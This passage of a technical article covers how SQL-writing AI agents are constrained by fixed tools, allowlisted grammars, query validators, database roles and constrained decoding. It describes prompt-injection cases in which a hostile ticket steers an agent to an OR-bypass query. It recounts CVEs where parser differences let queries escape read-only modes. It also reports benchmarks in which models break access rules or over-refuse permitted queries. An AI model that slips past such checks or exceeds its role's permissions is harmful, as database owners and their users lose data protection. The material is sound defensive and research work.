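  "permissions": [{
    "role": "support",
    "actions": [{
      "action": "read",
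      "fields": { "include": ["id", "customer_id", "order_date", "status"] }
    }]
  }]
}
```

If a member of staff asks how many orders since the start of November have each status, the agent calls `aggregate_records` with these arguments:

```
{
  "entity": "Orders",
  "function": "count",
  "field": "*",
  "filter": "order_date ge 2026-11-01",
  "groupby": ["status"]
}
```

The server checks the role's permissions, and a component called the query builder turns the arguments into SQL of roughly this form:

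```
SELECT status, COUNT(*) FROM dbo.orders
WHERE order_date >= '2026-11-01' GROUP BY status
```

The builder is ordinary code, so the same arguments always produce the same SQL.

Because `delete_record` needs the key of a single row, the agent cannot delete every order in one command, as `DELETE FROM orders` would. If its role has permission to delete orders, it can still delete them all by reading the order numbers and removing the rows one by one, but this takes longer and gives staff more time to notice. Developers can switch off `delete_record` for everyone or deny the permission to a role.

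Permissions don't cover the shop's refund rules either. A role that may change `status` can mark any order as refunded, whatever its age or price. InfoQ (2025) reported complaints on social networks that Data API builder lacked support for checks based on custom business logic and for updates across several entities. A stored procedure can supply both. Microsoft's *What's new in Data API builder version 2.0 (March 2026)* (2026) describes a setting that turns a procedure into a tool with its own name. If the shop ran on SQL Server, it could offer a version of `refund_order` this way and give the agent no permission to update orders.

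### Microsoft's reasons for leaving out text-to-SQL

None of the tools accept SQL, and Microsoft left text-to-SQL out on purpose. Its main argument is that models aren't deterministic and are most likely to make subtle errors in complex queries, which are often the ones users hope AI will write. The query builder, by contrast, produces well-formed SQL every time. Microsoft's *What questions will you ask your data agent?* (2026) adds a security argument and calls text-to-SQL "the SQL injection of the agentic age".

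The argument from determinism applies only to the query builder. The model still has to choose the entity, the filter and the function, and it may choose differently each time. One of Microsoft's own examples contains a wrong filter. The question is which customer brought in the most revenue over the past 12 months, but the sample tool call filters for orders since 1 January 2025. Microsoft published the example on 2 March 2026, so the filter covers fourteen months. The query builder translates the wrong date into valid SQL. Developers gain a translator that they can test once and whose output always stays within the declared entities.

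Complex queries cause errors, but an agent limited to simple operations must combine their results itself to answer a complex question. *InData* (K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models do this by replacing code with 100 tools that each perform one small step, such as filtering rows or averaging a column. The best of 15 open-source models, gpt-oss-120b, answered 97.3 percent of the easy questions with tools and 98.8 percent by writing Python. On the hard questions, which took the four best models about 16 tool calls on average, it answered 69.6 percent with tools and 94.0 percent with Python.

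The comparison favours Python, because K and colleagues kept only questions that at least four of five models could answer in Python with identical results. They also stopped each attempt at a hard question after 40 turns, a limit that gpt-oss-120b reached 15 percent of the time. Newer models may handle long sequences better. Microsoft's tools also need fewer calls, since one call to `aggregate_records` can filter, group and sum. Still, splitting a complex question into simple requests can move the errors into the sequence of requests, which nobody can review as a single query. Newer models are also better at SQL, and Momjian demonstrates in the presentation *Can AI Write SQL?* (last updated in May 2026) that AI can write it effectively.

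The tools reduce what an attacker can do, because none has an argument for `DROP TABLE` or for pairing every order with every other order. A hidden instruction in a ticket can still make the agent call any tool that its role permits. An administrator could also enforce the same limits on tables and columns for an agent that writes free-form SQL, so much of the protection comes from the permissions, whichever language the agent uses.

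Microsoft also describes hiding the database's schema from agents as an advantage. The developer can give tables and columns other names, and `describe_entities` returns only the names and descriptions in the configuration. It leaves out data types, keys and the parameters of stored procedures, so agents have to work these out from descriptions and error messages. Agents waste calls when they have to guess a key, and hiding the tables' real names adds little security if the permissions are sound.

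### Defaults that widen access

The declared entities are an allowlist, but several settings make it easy to permit more than intended. Microsoft's launch example declares a `Customers` entity with the permission `anonymous:*`, which lets anyone who can reach the server perform any action on that entity. In version 2.0, new configurations treat all requests as anonymous, so the permissions for `support` have no effect until the developer sets up a login system.

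Roles also inherit permissions. If the developer writes no entry for `support` on an entity, the role gets the permissions of logged-in users, or those of anonymous users if logged-in users have no entry either. Leaving `support` off the `staff` entity therefore doesn't stop the role from reading it if anonymous users can. A command-line option lists the resulting permissions.

Developers can expose tables by name pattern instead of declaring each one. The server reapplies the pattern whenever it starts, so a new table that matches becomes available to agents without anyone deciding that it should. Since June 2026, the packaged server has included a configuration that exposes every table in every schema and needs only database connection details, according to *My Favorite Undocumented Feature in SQL MCP Server* (Nixon, 2026). Nixon recommends it for quick prototypes. A developer who uses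 it should at least connect under a role with few permissions.

An optional setting narrows access by having the server sign in to a Microsoft SQL database as the user who made the request, so the database applies that user's permissions instead of a shared role's. This addresses the confused deputy problem, with the limits described earlier for a manager whose agent reads a hostile ticket. The setting requires Microsoft's own login service, and the developer has to turn off caching.

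### Menus and small languages

`refund_order`, a set of trusted documents and the custom tools in Google's MCP Toolbox all offer fixed operations. The agent picks one and supplies values, so a developer can read every query it could cause. Microsoft's `read_records` and `aggregate_records` form a small language, because their parts combine. On the five columns of `orders`, the agent can count all rows or apply one of five functions to one column, which makes 26 choices. It can group the result by any of 32 sets of columns, for a total of 832 combinations before filters, although some, such as the average status, make no sense. Filters can join any number of conditions with "and" and "or", so there is no fixed limit on the number of requests. Nobody can review them all, so the developer has to work out which entities, fields and rows they can reach.

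The language still leaves out much of SQL. `read_records` works on one table or view at a time and does not support joins, which combine rows from several tables. The release that Robles (2026), in *Data API builder 2.1.5*, announced in October lists improvements to the security of the MCP interface but no joins. Suppose a manager's agent can read every column of `customers`, `orders` and `tickets`:

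| Question | With the built-in tools |
|---|---|
| What is the status of order 4417? | One call to `read_records` |
| Which customers placed more than five orders this year? | One call to `aggregate_records` for their numbers, another to `read_records` for their names |
| Which orders cost more than the average? | One call for the average, another with that figure in a filter |
| How much did we take in each month of 2026? | One call per month, because the tool groups by columns and not by parts of a date |
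| Which customers have written to us but never ordered? | One list of customer numbers from `tickets` and another from `orders`, which the agent compares itself |

In SQL, the last question takes one statement with two queries nested inside it:

```
SELECT name FROM customers
WHERE id IN (SELECT customer_id FROM tickets)
  AND id NOT IN (SELECT customer_id FROM orders)
```

The agent can compare the lists when there are a few dozen customers, but with a hundred thousand it would have to read both page by page into its context. Data API builder can return related records through its separate GraphQL interface, as Microsoft's *Relationship Advice from Data API builder* (2023) explains, but the seven tools don't use it. For joins, Microsoft recommends that a developer create a view or a stored procedure and declare it as an entity. This works well for expected questions, but when an unexpected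 one comes up, the manager has to wait for a developer or trust the agent to combine the results.

### The cost of many tools

A fixed set of operations has to grow with every new question it is meant to support. Agents usually receive the name, description and arguments of every tool before the user has asked anything, so a large set fills the context window. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) reports that PayPal's tool definitions together take up 140,200 tokens, or 70.1 percent of a 200,000-token context window.

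The number of tools alone is a poor guide to how many tokens they take. The 29 tools in the tests in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) took just over 2,000 tokens, or about 70 each. At Alibaba Cloud, Li, Song and colleagues counted more than 166,000 tokens on some models for 120 network management tools, or about 1,400 each (*Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, 2026).

Models also choose less accurately when they have more tools to choose from. On ToolBench, a public benchmark, Li and colleagues gave a Qwen model the definitions of every available tool. It picked the right one 92.4 percent of the time from 15 tools and 78.2 percent from 640. In another test, the share of requests in which a model called no tool rose from 8 to 19 percent as they added tools. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites earlier studies that found similar tools cause problems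 too. A shop could easily end up with similar tools such as `get_order_status`, `get_order_details` and `get_order_history`.

Giving a capable model 100 tools with short definitions does not necessarily hurt its performance. K and colleagues compared their full set of 100 tools with a short list of only the tools that appeared in a known solution to each question. On easy questions, the small model xLAM-1B scored 42.8 percent with the short list and 11.1 percent with the full set, while gpt-oss-120b rose from 92.0 to 98.3 percent. They suggest that large models benefit from the flexibility. The short list contained the tools for one solution, so a model that thought of a different solution could not carry it out.

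Microsoft limits the set to seven tools so that their definitions leave room in the context for the model's reasoning. Calling `describe_entities` uses some of that room because it adds entity names and descriptions to the context. The agent can reduce this by requesting only the names first, then the fields of the entities it needs.

Alibaba Cloud's gateway, a program between agents and their tools, keeps the large set of tools but lets agents search it. The agent describes its task and gets back the 15 closest matches. In a test with typical customer requests, compared with showing the model 372 tools, search cut the average time to choose a tool from 55.7 to 6.2 seconds and the number of tokens used from about 506,000 to 21,000. With 3,616 tools to search, the right one was among the 15 matches 98.2 percent of the time, and the model chose it 81.6 percent of the time.

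Search results don't limit an agent's authority, because the agent writes the search text, which a hidden instruction can influence. An agent that learns the name of a tool it wasn't shown can still use that tool if the server accepts the call. Li and colleagues' gateway therefore applies each user's permissions when it lists, searches for and calls tools. When a developer switches off a tool, Microsoft's server removes it from the list and refuses calls to it.

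## Checking a query against an allowlisted grammar

Microsoft's seven tools don't let the agent write SQL, so it can't use joins or nested queries. A validator between the agent and the database lets the agent keep writing SQL, but checks each query against a policy before the database runs it. The shop could put a validator inside `run_query` without changing the tool's name or argument.

Unlike Su and Wassermann's SQLCHECK, a validator ignores where the text came from and judges what the query would do.

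### From text to verdict

The validator first splits the query into words, numbers and symbols, and a parser arranges these into a parse tree. If the query doesn't parse, the validator rejects it. Otherwise it visits each node of the tree, records the statement type and every table, column and function, and compares these with the policy. It then passes the query unchanged, rewrites it (for instance by adding a row limit), or rejects it with an error message.

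Searching the text for forbidden words rejects some harmless queries and misses some forbidden ones, though it is simpler than parsing. A search for `delete` would reject `SELECT id FROM tickets WHERE message LIKE '%delete my account%'`, which is harmless because the word is part of a quoted string, as the parse tree shows. A search for `staff.salary` would miss `SELECT s.salary FROM staff AS s`, where the validator has to trace the alias `s` back to `staff`.

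Most validators parse with a large part of SQL's grammar and leave the decisions to the walk. A developer can instead give the parser a grammar that contains only permitted queries. This one lets the shop's customers ask about their own orders:

```
query  = "SELECT" item {"," item} "FROM orders"
         "WHERE customer_id = :customer" {"AND" test}
         ["GROUP BY" column]
item   = column | "COUNT(*)" | "SUM(amount)"
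test   = column sign value
column = "id" | "order_date" | "status" | "amount"
sign   = "=" | "<" | ">" | "<=" | ">="
value  = number | quoted letters, digits and hyphens
```

Curly brackets mark a part that may occur zero or more times. Square brackets mark an optional part, and a vertical bar separates alternatives. `:customer` is a placeholder that the application fills in from the login after the check.

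If customer 208 asks how many orders of each status they have placed this year, the agent might write:

```
SELECT status, COUNT(*) FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = :customer AND order_date >= '2026-01-01'
GROUP BY status
```

The parser matches `status` and `COUNT(*)` as two items, then finds the required fixed text. It reads the date condition as one test with a column, an operator and a value, and reads `status` as the grouping column. No text is left over, so the query passes. The validator adds `LIMIT 100`, and the application puts 208 in the placeholder.

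A hostile customer might persuade the agent to write this instead:

```
SELECT id, amount FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = :customer OR amount > 0
```

PostgreSQL would run this query and return every order with a positive amount, whoever placed it. The validator's parser matches everything up to `:customer`. At that point the grammar allows only AND, GROUP BY or the end of the query, but the next word is OR, so the validator rejects it. No rule in the grammar contains OR, so the developer didn't have to recognise it as a danger. `staff` and DELETE fail for the same reason.

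The grammar also rejects some harmless queries. An agent that puts the date filter before the customer filter gets an error, although the meaning is the same. If a customer wants to see orders that are either shipped or delivered, the agent has to send two queries.

The developer wrote this allowlist by hand, but other systems learn one from past traffic. Software can also apply a grammar while the model generates the query.

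### Query control

Database researchers worked on this approach before agents existed. *Don't Even Ask* (Shay, Blumenthal et al., 2019) calls it query control and defines it as examining each query before it runs and allowing or denying it under a preset policy. An older method decides which data a user may see, typically with a view, which is a named query that shows only part of the data.

Shay and colleagues came to the idea through encrypted databases, in which no single party may learn both the query and the contents. Enforcing a view requires someone who can see either the query or the contents, which such a system may forbid. Shay and colleagues also recommend query control for laws and regulations that are hard to express as views. In *SoK*, a survey of encrypted databases, Fuller, Varia and colleagues (2017) give the example of a rule that every query must specify at least five columns,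 so that users make targeted searches. A view cannot express this rule because it controls which data users can see, not the form of their queries.

Rules of this kind are common in contracts. Upadhyaya, Balazinska and Suciu, in *Automatic Enforcement of Data Use Policies with DataLawyer*, looked at 13 data providers and found terms of use at every one, about eight pages long on average. Their system, DataLawyer, checks each query against such terms before the database runs it. The rules below come from providers' terms or are variants that they wrote to test the system:

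| Rule | What the checker needs |
|---|---|
| Do not combine this map data with any other data | The query |
| Make at most 350 calls an hour | A log of earlier calls |
| At most 10 students may query patient records in any 14 days | The query, the log and a list of students |
| At least 10 patients must contribute to each row of an answer | The query and the data |

A view can show or hide the map data, but it doesn't control what a query joins visible data to. A developer could enforce the last rule with views of ready-made totals, but only for the groupings someone had prepared.

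DataLawyer's policies are SQL queries that search the log and the data for violations. If a policy returns a row, DataLawyer refuses the user's query and shows that policy's error message. To check the rule on ten patients, it also has to run a variant of the user's query to find which rows contributed to the answer. Upadhyaya and colleagues found that a simple implementation of these checks could take ten to a hundred times as long as the user's query. Their optimisations cut the checking time in many cases to a few percent of the query's running time.

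DataLawyer is meant for honest users who find it hard to remember a dataset's terms of use. Its designers concede that a malicious user could, with some effort, extract all the data without breaking a rule. An agent that has taken in a hostile instruction is more like the malicious user, and it can send a long series of queries quickly.

ServiceNow, a commercial platform that companies use to manage internal requests and records, lets administrators decide who may run range queries or matching queries on sensitive data. This matters because a filter can reveal a value that the results don't show. For example, someone who may filter `staff` by salary but not display it can narrow down a colleague's pay by searching for employees who earn over €50,000, then over €60,000, and so on.

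### A validator for SQL that models write

HeimdaLLM is Andrew Moffat's (2023) open-source validator for queries from language models. In the main example, a customer of a film-rental shop asks how much they have spent each month. The model writes a query that joins three tables and sums the payments. HeimdaLLM resolves the aliases, removes two forbidden columns and lowers the row limit to 10. It then checks the joins, the filter on the customer's identity and the two functions in the query.

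Ten rows are enough for the four months in the example, but a customer with two years of rentals would get only ten of the 24 months. Since the query has no ORDER BY, they could be any ten. The model may present the partial list as complete unless the application tells it about the limit. By contrast, sql-guardrail's *SQL safety validator for LLM-generated queries* never rewrites a query. It returns a list of reasons that the developer can pass back to the model.

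HeimdaLLM's *SQL* describes a grammar that covers only SELECT and excludes variants that lock rows or copy results into a new table. A second component, the constraint validator, holds the developer's policy on columns, joins, functions and required filters. In about 25 lines of code, the policy in HeimdaLLM's *Validation only* requires a filter on the customer's number, permits two joins and limits results to ten rows.

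HeimdaLLM's grammar allows OR, so it has to make sure that a required filter can't be bypassed. It starts at the top of the WHERE clause. If the conditions there are joined by OR, it counts none of them as a required filter and looks no deeper. If they are joined by AND, it ticks off any required filter among them and then repeats the procedure inside each remaining condition. The filter must therefore connect to the top of the clause through AND alone. Applied to the shop:

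| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| `customer_id = :customer AND (status = 'shipped' OR status = 'delivered')` | Passes |
| `(customer_id = :customer AND status = 'shipped') OR amount > 0` | Refused |
| `(customer_id = :customer AND status = 'shipped') OR (customer_id = :customer AND amount > 50)` | Refused, although it is safe |

The last condition allows only the customer's own orders, because each side of the OR contains the filter. HeimdaLLM's rule is enough for safety but stricter than necessary. A model can usually rewrite such a query with the filter in front.

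Outer joins are a subtler risk. An ordinary join drops rows that have no match in the other table, while an outer join keeps them. If the customer filter is part of the join condition, an outer join can return other customers' rows as "unmatched". HeimdaLLM rejects all outer joins, which also rules out the usual way of finding customers who have never placed an order. By default it also rejects queries that filter, sort or group by any column the agent may not display, which would stop the salary search. Moffat admits this can be overly restrictive, and a developer can set separate lists of columns for displaying and filtering.

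### Denylists and functions

A developer can also write the policy as a denylist and let through everything that isn't on it. This breaks fewer legitimate queries, but a denylist is hard to keep complete because PostgreSQL alone has thousands of built-in functions, extensions add more, and new versions appear every year. Nobody may notice a missing entry until an attacker finds it, whereas a gap in an allowlist makes a legitimate query fail and somebody complains.

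In five weeks of 2026, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, published four bulletins about failed read-only modes in its MCP servers, each under a number from CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. On 4 September, AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) disclosed that the PostgreSQL server's list of disallowed inputs was incomplete, so crafted SQL could change data. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) described a second gap in the same check, which let a query run operating-system commands on the database's host if the role had very high privileges. Version 1.1.7 fixes both. The same mistake is possible without SQL. AWS's *CVE-2026-18954* (2026), published on 5 August, reported that in versions before 1.0.12 of a server for DocumentDB, which stores documents instead of tables, the read-only mode failed to block two operations that write data.

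An allowlist of statement types is much shorter, but even one that contains only SELECT doesn't guarantee that an agent can only read data, because a SELECT statement can call functions that do more than compute a value. If the shop's developer had created `refund_order` as a function instead of a procedure, `SELECT refund_order(4417, 12)` would mark an order as refunded, even though it looks like a read. Other functions can read files on the server or end another user's connection.

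The read-only tool in ExecuteAutomation's database server for MCP checked only how a query began, so a query that passed could contain further statements or call functions with side effects (CVE-2025-59333). The vulnerability's entry in OSV, an open catalogue of vulnerabilities, lists no repaired version and advises users to restrict the server's permissions in the database (*GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw*, 16 September 2025).

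The policy therefore also needs an allowlist of functions, and the walk must reach every place in the tree where a function call can appear. Postgres MCP Pro, a popular server that advertises safe SQL parsing for production use, checked function names, but OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) records that it skipped one part of the tree, which let an agent in restricted mode read files on the server. OSV published the flaw on 4 September 2026. The security company IONIX later reported that a fix was under review but had not yet been released.

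### Two readings of one text

Even a complete policy protects the database only if both programs read the query the same way. Write T_V(t) for the parse tree that the validator builds from a text t, T_D(t) for the tree that the database builds, and P for the policy. The validator checks P on its own tree, while the database runs the other one. The check is sound if, for every text t:

$$P(T_V(t)) \Rightarrow P(T_D(t))$$

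The validator's check is reliable whenever the validator and the database parse a query into identical trees. Where the trees differ, an attacker may find a harmful query that the validator accepts. SQL dialects have many such differences. In MySQL, a backslash before a quotation mark normally makes the mark part of the quoted text, but in PostgreSQL the backslash is normally an ordinary character and the quotation mark ends the text. A validator that applied MySQL's rule to a query meant for PostgreSQL could treat a passage as data when the database would run it as SQL.

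pgAdmin, a widely used program for administering PostgreSQL, had a similar problem. Its AI assistant runs a model's queries inside a read-only transaction, a group of operations in which PostgreSQL blocks writes. After researchers found a way out of the transaction, version 9.16 added a check that used the parsing library sqlparse to allow only a single statement of a harmless type. OSV's *CVE-2026-17351* (2026), published on 31 July, explains that a query could still pass the check and leave the transaction because sqlparse and PostgreSQL split the same text into words and symbols differently. OSV rates the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10.

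AWS's MySQL server searched the text of a query for patterns instead of parsing it. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) traces the server's flaw to comments inside a query, which the database treats as blank space but the pattern matcher did not. AWS announced the fix, version 1.0.23, on 9 September 2026.

Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL treated the agent's text as a single statement, but the database accepted several, so an agent could write outside the read-only transaction. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes the fix, which sends the text as a prepared statement. The text has no placeholders to protect, but the fix blocks additional statements because PostgreSQL allows only one statement in each prepared statement.

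A researcher first reported the flaw on 27 November 2024, eight days after the server's release. Zed Industries, which makes a code editor, released a corrected copy on 9 April 2025. Anthropic corrected its source code on 29 May and retired the server the same day, without publishing a corrected package. In August, people were still downloading the vulnerable package about 21,000 times a week.

One way to narrow the gap between the two readings is to use the database's own parser. For example, gokiwitech's *pgwarden-mcp* server, a modified copy of Postgres MCP Pro, parses queries with pglast, a library that contains PostgreSQL's parser. The resulting parse tree doesn't always show what a name refers to. In PostgreSQL, `"CUSTOMERS"` in quotation marks is a different table from `customers`. Since the parse tree doesn't record which form the agent wrote, pgwarden rejects any name that isn't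 in lower case. It also rejects `SELECT *` on a table with hidden columns, because it has no list of the table's columns to check.

A validator can also convert its parse tree back into SQL and send that to the database in place of the agent's text, which removes comments and unusual spacing. Developers who use sql-guardrail instead run the exact string it checked. This makes queries easier to trace, but the database may still parse the string differently from the validator.

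The shop's grammar is small, which leaves little for two parsers to read differently. It allows no comments or semicolons, and quoted text can contain only letters, digits and hyphens. If the shop later wants to search for a customer whose name has an apostrophe, such as O'Brien, the agent can send the name separately as a parameter.

### What a validator adds to a role

AWS regards its validators as a secondary defence. In its bulletins on the PostgreSQL server, it calls a role with minimal privileges "the strongest control", and AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) describes the MySQL server's read-only mode as "a best-effort safeguard". The cases above support that view. The database applies a role's permissions to its own interpretation of the query, so an attacker can't exploit a difference between that interpretation and the validator's. If these servers had connected under roles without write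 permission, the database would have refused most of the writes that the validators missed. The attack on the host through AWS's PostgreSQL server worked only with a role that few agents could ever need.

HeimdaLLM's *Safely executing LLM-generated SQL* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Moffat compares six ways to run such queries and considers only two of them complete in theory: validation and giving each user a separate copy of their own data. But he judges each method on its own. He rates row-level security lower because it doesn't stop an agent from altering or dropping tables, which a suitable database role would prevent. His ratings also imply that database permissions are more reliable than validation. By his account, permissions fail only through misconfiguration or a bug in the database, whereas a validator has to handle the full complexity of SQL.

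AWS recommends making every transaction under its role read-only, but in PostgreSQL that setting is a default, which a session can turn off. In *Read-only connection mode for AI workflows*, Arye complains that a model can undo the setting in "all kinds of clever ways" and asks PostgreSQL's developers for a read-only mode that SQL cannot undo. One person replied on pgsql-hackers, the developers' mailing list, that this is a fundamental feature and that MCP has now created the demand for it. Until such a mode exists, the role must not have write permission.

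A role also doesn't separate users who share it. Datadog's researchers point out that the reference server reused connections, so one user's agent could change a setting, such as the time limit for queries, and make the next user's queries fail. A minimal role would not have prevented this, but a validator that accepts only single SELECT statements would have, provided its list of allowed functions excluded those that change settings. The corrected server closes each connection after use.

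A validator can also set conditions on how an agent reads a table that its role may access. In pgwarden's example policy, `SELECT id FROM customers` fails because it doesn't filter by tenant. This catches queries where the model accidentally omits the filter and would return every tenant's data. pgwarden also requires the filter to compare the tenant column with fixed values, since values taken from another query could include every tenant. But it doesn't check which tenant the agent named, so `WHERE tenant_id = 99` passes for any user, a weakness that the placeholder in the shop's grammar avoids. gokiwitech calls the rule a guardrail and leaves tenant isolation to the database.

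Limits on a query's shape are also hard to express as permissions. pgwarden adds `LIMIT 500` to a query without a limit and lowers any limit above 5,000, which keeps a query from filling the model's context with a whole table. A row limit doesn't cap the database's work, however. A query that counts every pair of orders returns a single row after the database has gone through a trillion pairs. A list of permitted joins blocks that query before it runs, while a database time limit stops it only after it has used some of the server's capacity.

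When a query lacks the tenant filter, pgwarden also returns an error with the name of the missing column, so the model can add the filter and try again. If the database ran the query instead, the model would have no indication that the result was too broad. A manipulated agent can use the same errors to learn which queries will pass, so developers should assume that an attacker knows the policy.

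## Rules given in the prompt and rules built into decoding

A validator checks a query after the model writes it. A developer can also try to stop the model from writing a forbidden query. The easier way is to put the access rules in the prompt and ask the model to follow them, which makes a forbidden column less likely to appear. The harder way is to change the program that runs the model so that the model can't output the column's name.

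### A benchmark with access rules

Most text-to-SQL benchmarks assume that the user may read everything. In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added roles to three of them: the older and widely used Spider, BIRD, and LiveSQLBench, which imitates company workloads and includes queries that change data. A language model read each database's schema, inferred what kind of organisation might use it, and proposed roles with permissions for particular columns and operations. A program rejected sets of roles that were too similar, too strict or too permissive, and four annotators reviewed the rest. Pairing 3,160 questions with these roles produced 21,502 pairs over 53 databases. Just over 40 percent of the pairs are less realistic because they involve administrator roles whose permissions a program picked at random.

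Every question comes with a reference query Y*, which the benchmark treats as correct. If Perm(Y*) is the set of permissions that this query needs and Π_r is the set that role r has, the right decision is:

$$\text{allow if } \mathrm{Perm}(Y^*) \subseteq \Pi_r, \quad \text{otherwise deny}$$

The model receives the question, the schema and the role's permissions, and returns either a query or a refusal. There are six possible outcomes:

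| Outcome | Right decision | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Allow | Writes a permitted query with the right result |
| Wrong | Allow | Writes a permitted query with the wrong result |
| Over-refusal | Allow | Refuses |
| Proper refusal | Deny | Refuses |
| Violation correct | Deny, or the query exceeds the role's permissions | Writes a query with the right result |
| Violation wrong | Deny, or the query exceeds the role's permissions | Writes a query with the wrong result |

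The violation rate is the share of all pairs that end in either kind of violation. A model could bring it to zero by refusing everything, so Fei and colleagues also measure how often users get what they are entitled to:

$$\text{Safe-EX} = \frac{C}{N_+}$$

C is the number of correct outcomes, and N₊ is the number of pairs for which the right decision is to allow the query.

### How often models broke the rules

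The table gives violations and over-refusals as percentages of all pairs:

| Model | Spider: violations | Spider: over-refusals | BIRD: violations | BIRD: over-refusals | LiveSQLBench: violations | LiveSQLBench: over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 10.5 | 0.7 | 17.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 1.8 | 13.3 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 2.1 | 2.4 | 8.8 | 1.4 | 26.8 | 6.1 |
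| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9 | 2.1 | 21.2 | 0.9 | 35.3 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.0 | 10.4 | 29.7 | 5.1 | 25.4 | 12.2 |
| Snowflake-R1-7b | 48.7 | 0.1 | 65.1 | 0.1 | 82.0 | 0.3 |

Snowflake-R1-7b, a small model trained to write SQL, answered almost every question. On the original Spider questions, without access rules, it scored higher than GPT-5, at 78.1 percent against 74.4 percent. GPT-5's Safe-EX was 67.6 percent on Spider, 59.3 percent on BIRD and 28.7 percent on LiveSQLBench.

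These percentages include pairs where the model was right to answer. On LiveSQLBench, the correct response was to refuse for 76 percent of pairs, so GPT-5 may have failed on nearly a quarter of those.

Violations also became more common on harder questions. Much of the increase arose because harder questions tend to need more columns, so fewer roles may ask them and more of the questions call for a refusal. On BIRD, GPT-5's violation rate rose from 9.4 percent on simple questions to 13.3 percent on challenging ones. Llama3-SQLCoder-8b almost never refused, so its rate, which rose from 61 to 81 percent, roughly matches the share of questions that called for a refusal. Measured against those shares, GPT-5 failed about 15 percent of the time on simple questions and 16 percent on challenging ones, while the non-reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2 went from about 72 to 86 percent. Fei and colleagues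 explain the overall increase differently, suggesting that on harder tasks models put writing a working query ahead of the access rules.

A query can count as a violation in this benchmark even if it reads only permitted data. On BIRD, GPT-5-mini committed about 194 violations in each run of 1,534 questions. In 126 of them, it should have refused but instead answered a different question, using only columns that the role could read. The shop's database would run such a query without an error, and the user would get a misleading answer but no forbidden data. Only about 69 queries per run, or 4.5 percent of the questions, named a real column that the role could not read.

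### Hiding columns, training and second models

Leaving forbidden columns out of the schema that the model sees does not reliably reduce violations. When Fei and colleagues tried this on BIRD, the non-reasoning DeepSeek model's violation rate fell from 49.9 to 40.1 percent, but GPT-5-mini's rose from 12.7 to 26.8 percent. GPT-5-mini also named real but forbidden columns about twice as often, even though the prompt no longer listed them; a name like `salary` is easy to guess. Hiding columns works better as part of a design like the one in *Schema-First Retrieval* (2026), in which a program also parses the finished query and rejects it if it uses a table the user may not read.

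Training made models cautious but not good at telling permitted questions from forbidden ones. After Fei and colleagues trained Llama3-SQLCoder-8b on questions with access rules, its violation rate on Spider fell from 50.4 to 5.6 percent, but its over-refusal rate rose from zero to 20.4 percent and its Safe-EX fell from 60.5 to 45.2 percent. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped some models and made others worse.

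Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, tested whether access rules are enforced better when a second model checks the first model's queries. They gave each database four roles, ranging from full access to access to only a few harmless tables. In the single-model setup, the model saw the access rules and either wrote a query or refused. In the two-model setup, one model wrote the query without seeing the rules, and the second checked it against them. They scored refusals with F1, which is 1 if a model refuses every forbidden request and no permitted one. With GPT-4o-mini in both positions and no worked examples, adding the second model raised the score from 0.797 to 0.877 on Spider and from 0.701 to 0.852 on BIRD.

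Results depended on both the choice of checker and the length of the rules. When Llama 3.1 checked GPT-4o-mini's queries on Spider, nearly half of the requests it refused were permitted ones. On BIRD, the pair of GPT-4o-mini models wrongly let through 5.5 percent of queries when the rules averaged 2,700 characters and 33 percent when they averaged 22,700, a length that a company with many tables and roles could easily reach. Smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then the forbidden query anyway, and an application that ignored the refusal might extract the query and run it.

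Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so the exact rates are out of date, but more recent work on other kinds of tool call suggests that the problem remains. In *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), agents could disclose four prohibited fields of a user's profile through their tool calls. They did so in 20 of 30 sessions when the prompt had no rule against it, and in 40 of 90 when it had one. The rate fell from 60 percent under the mildest rule to 27 percent under the strictest. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) describes another weakness of rules in a prompt. Over a long session, query results can fill the model's limited context and push out the rules, and the agent then stops following them.

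### Blocking tokens as the model writes

A model writes a query one token at a time. At each step it gives a score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary of tens of thousands. The program running the model turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. In constrained decoding, another program first works out which tokens may come next and masks all others by setting their scores to minus infinity, which gives them a probability of zero.

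Let h be the prompt and the text so far, V_C(h) the set of permitted next tokens, and P the model's own probabilities. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the probability of token s after masking in essentially this form:

$$P_C(s \mid h) = \begin{cases} P(s \mid h)/Z(h) & \text{if } s \in V_C(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad Z(h) = \sum_{s' \in V_C(h)} P(s' \mid h)$$

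Suppose the model has written `SELECT name,` and gives `salary` a probability of 0.80, `job` 0.15 and `id` 0.05. If the mask blocks `salary`, the permitted columns have a total probability Z of 0.20, and dividing by Z raises `job` to 0.75 and `id` to 0.25. A hostile ticket might push `salary` up to 0.99 before masking, but its probability after masking would still be zero. The ticket could still affect how the model chooses among the permitted columns.

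For SQL, the method goes back to *PICARD* (Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau, 2021). Models at the time often wrote SQL that no database could run. PICARD parses the query as the model writes it and rejects any token that would make it invalid. It works on several partial queries at once and, to save time, checks only the most likely next tokens for each. *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* (2022) gives the malformed call `count ()` and a reference to a nonexistent table named `vocal` as examples of what PICARD filters out. According to ServiceNow's *PICARD algorithm achieves state-of-the-art performance for text-to-SQL*, a T5 model with PICARD answered 75.1 percent of Spider's test questions correctly, while the next four systems scored between 68 and 71 percent.

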